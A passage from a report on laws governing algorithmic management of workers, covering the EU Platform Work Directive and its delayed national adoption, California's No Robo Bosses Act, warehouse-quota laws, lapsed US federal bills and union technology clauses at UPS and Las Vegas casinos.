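The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, closes much of the gap left by the Dutch rulings. It covers decisions that software makes or supports. A platform that suspends or closes an account must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. These rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

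Two weeks without income is a long time for a driver the software has wrongly flagged, but many drivers now have no such deadline. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that nearly a third of respondents to Human Rights Watch's Texas survey said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared. Simet and Bacciarelli work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the directive.

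The directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, or using data to predict whether they will join a union or strike. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel to talk to one another. In 2020, a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for couriers who missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The system treated every absence alike, so it penalized strikers without identifying them. Deliveroo disagreed with the ruling and said it no longer used that system.

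Under the directive, the law will also presume that someone whose work is controlled by a platform is an employee, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed. Employees can claim the minimum wage and sick pay, which may help them more than an explanation of the algorithm.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that Germany and Denmark had not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the change to weaken existing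 labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. The Commission can sue late governments in the EU's Court of Justice, but the cases can take years. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late to adopt a directive on whistle-blowers.

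Warehouse workers, nurses and call-centre staff fall outside the directive unless they work through a platform. The GDPR covers them, and the AI Act's delayed rules on high-risk systems will too. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workplaces, but the EU has not adopted one. *Future of Work in Europe* states the Commission's general position that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight.

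### California's No Robo Bosses Act

No US federal law gives workers a right like Article 22, but California has passed a narrower one. State Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. It would also have banned using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Employers would have had to give notice when they used a system and again when it led to discipline or dismissal. According to Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025), each violation would have cost $500, and workers could not have sued under the act.

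Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. HR Dive reported that he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the restrictions were too broad and duplicated existing regulation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. Virginia's then governor, Glenn Youngkin, had vetoed a wider AI bill that March, arguing that it would discourage investment and job creation.

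The objection to the notices has some merit. SB 7 covered hiring, promotion and scheduling as well as dismissal, and a worker who receives a notice about every program that plans a shift will probably stop reading them. The objection is much weaker against human review before a dismissal. Uber and many other companies say they already review dismissals this way, so the extra cost should be small if they do it properly.

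McNerney's second bill, SB 947, was much narrower and focused on discipline and dismissal. The Assembly passed it 53–14 and the Senate 28–10, according to Sen. McNerney's office. Newsom signed it at the end of September 2026, and the bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), announced the signing of its AI bills on 30 September.

The law distinguishes between relying solely and relying primarily on an automated system, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). An employer may not rely solely on such a system to fire or discipline someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The employer must then give the worker written notice that it primarily used AI, a description of the data and the name of someone who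 can explain the decision. Workers could also request the data behind the decision, according to an article on the bill that McNerney's office republished.

The picker could use that data to show that she was idle because of the jam. But the duties to corroborate and give notice apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on the software's output. As with New York's hiring law, an employer could say that they don't apply because the output was only one factor among several. A reviewer could also cite an earlier warning from the same faulty software as corroboration for the dismissal.

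Newsom signed other workplace laws in the same week, including bans on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states. California already regulated warehouse quotas, so Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center overstated the lack of regulation when she said that until then there had been "literally no rules of the road" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

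### Warehouse-quota laws

California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, was the first state law on warehouse quotas. It applies to large warehouse employers, which must give each worker a written description of any quota and of the possible penalties for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who believe a quota breaks this rule can request 90 days of their own speed data. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

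None of these laws sets a maximum speed. The St. Louis packer in the Senate report had 11 minutes an hour left after packing her 80 orders at the allotted speed. A law like California's would require that this be enough time to use the toilet, including the walk there and back, but would not limit the number of orders. Minnesota goes further by requiring the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30 percent above the industry average.

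In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses, a total of $5.9 million. The commissioner said Amazon had failed to give workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner considered such comparisons exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent.

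There is little evidence on whether quota laws reduce injuries. Amazon's national injury rate has fallen since 2022, but it includes warehouses in states without these laws. Comparing warehouses in states with and without the laws, before and after each law took effect, would provide much better evidence. Even then, a small effect could mean that the laws don't work or that employers ignore them.

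### The federal bills

Senate Democrats led by Bob Casey introduced two bills in 2023 that would have created national rules. The No Robot Bosses Act would have banned employers from relying only on automated systems for employment decisions, and required human oversight and testing for discrimination. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would have made employers disclose how they monitor workers and barred them from collecting data on union activity.

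The disclosure rule would have made it easier to prove that an employer had illegally monitored union organizers. Both bills expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a later version.

### What unions have negotiated

A union can negotiate rules for technology at a particular workplace and enforce them through grievances, without waiting for a legislature to act. The National Labor Relations Act requires unionized employers to bargain over working conditions, and the labour board ruled in 1997 that these include the use of hidden cameras.

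The delivery company UPS tracks its drivers' vans closely, but its contract with the Teamsters union bars it from dismissing a driver based solely on tracking data, except for dishonesty. In 2023 the union also won a ban on cameras that film drivers inside the van. UPS can still use tracking data to plan routes, so the contract limits the use of data against workers more than it limits data collection.

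The Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas focused on job losses. Its 2023 contracts with the large casino companies require the companies to give advance notice of new technology that affects jobs, and to pay $2,000 in severance for each year of service if the technology eliminates a worker's job. The severance makes replacing experienced staff more expensive, but casinos can still do it.

These clauses can be more precise than a statute because both sides know the equipment. They also depend on the union's strength. UPS drivers, for example, had threatened a national strike before their 2023 deal. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and independent contractors, including most ride-hailing drivers, have no federal right to bargain collectively.
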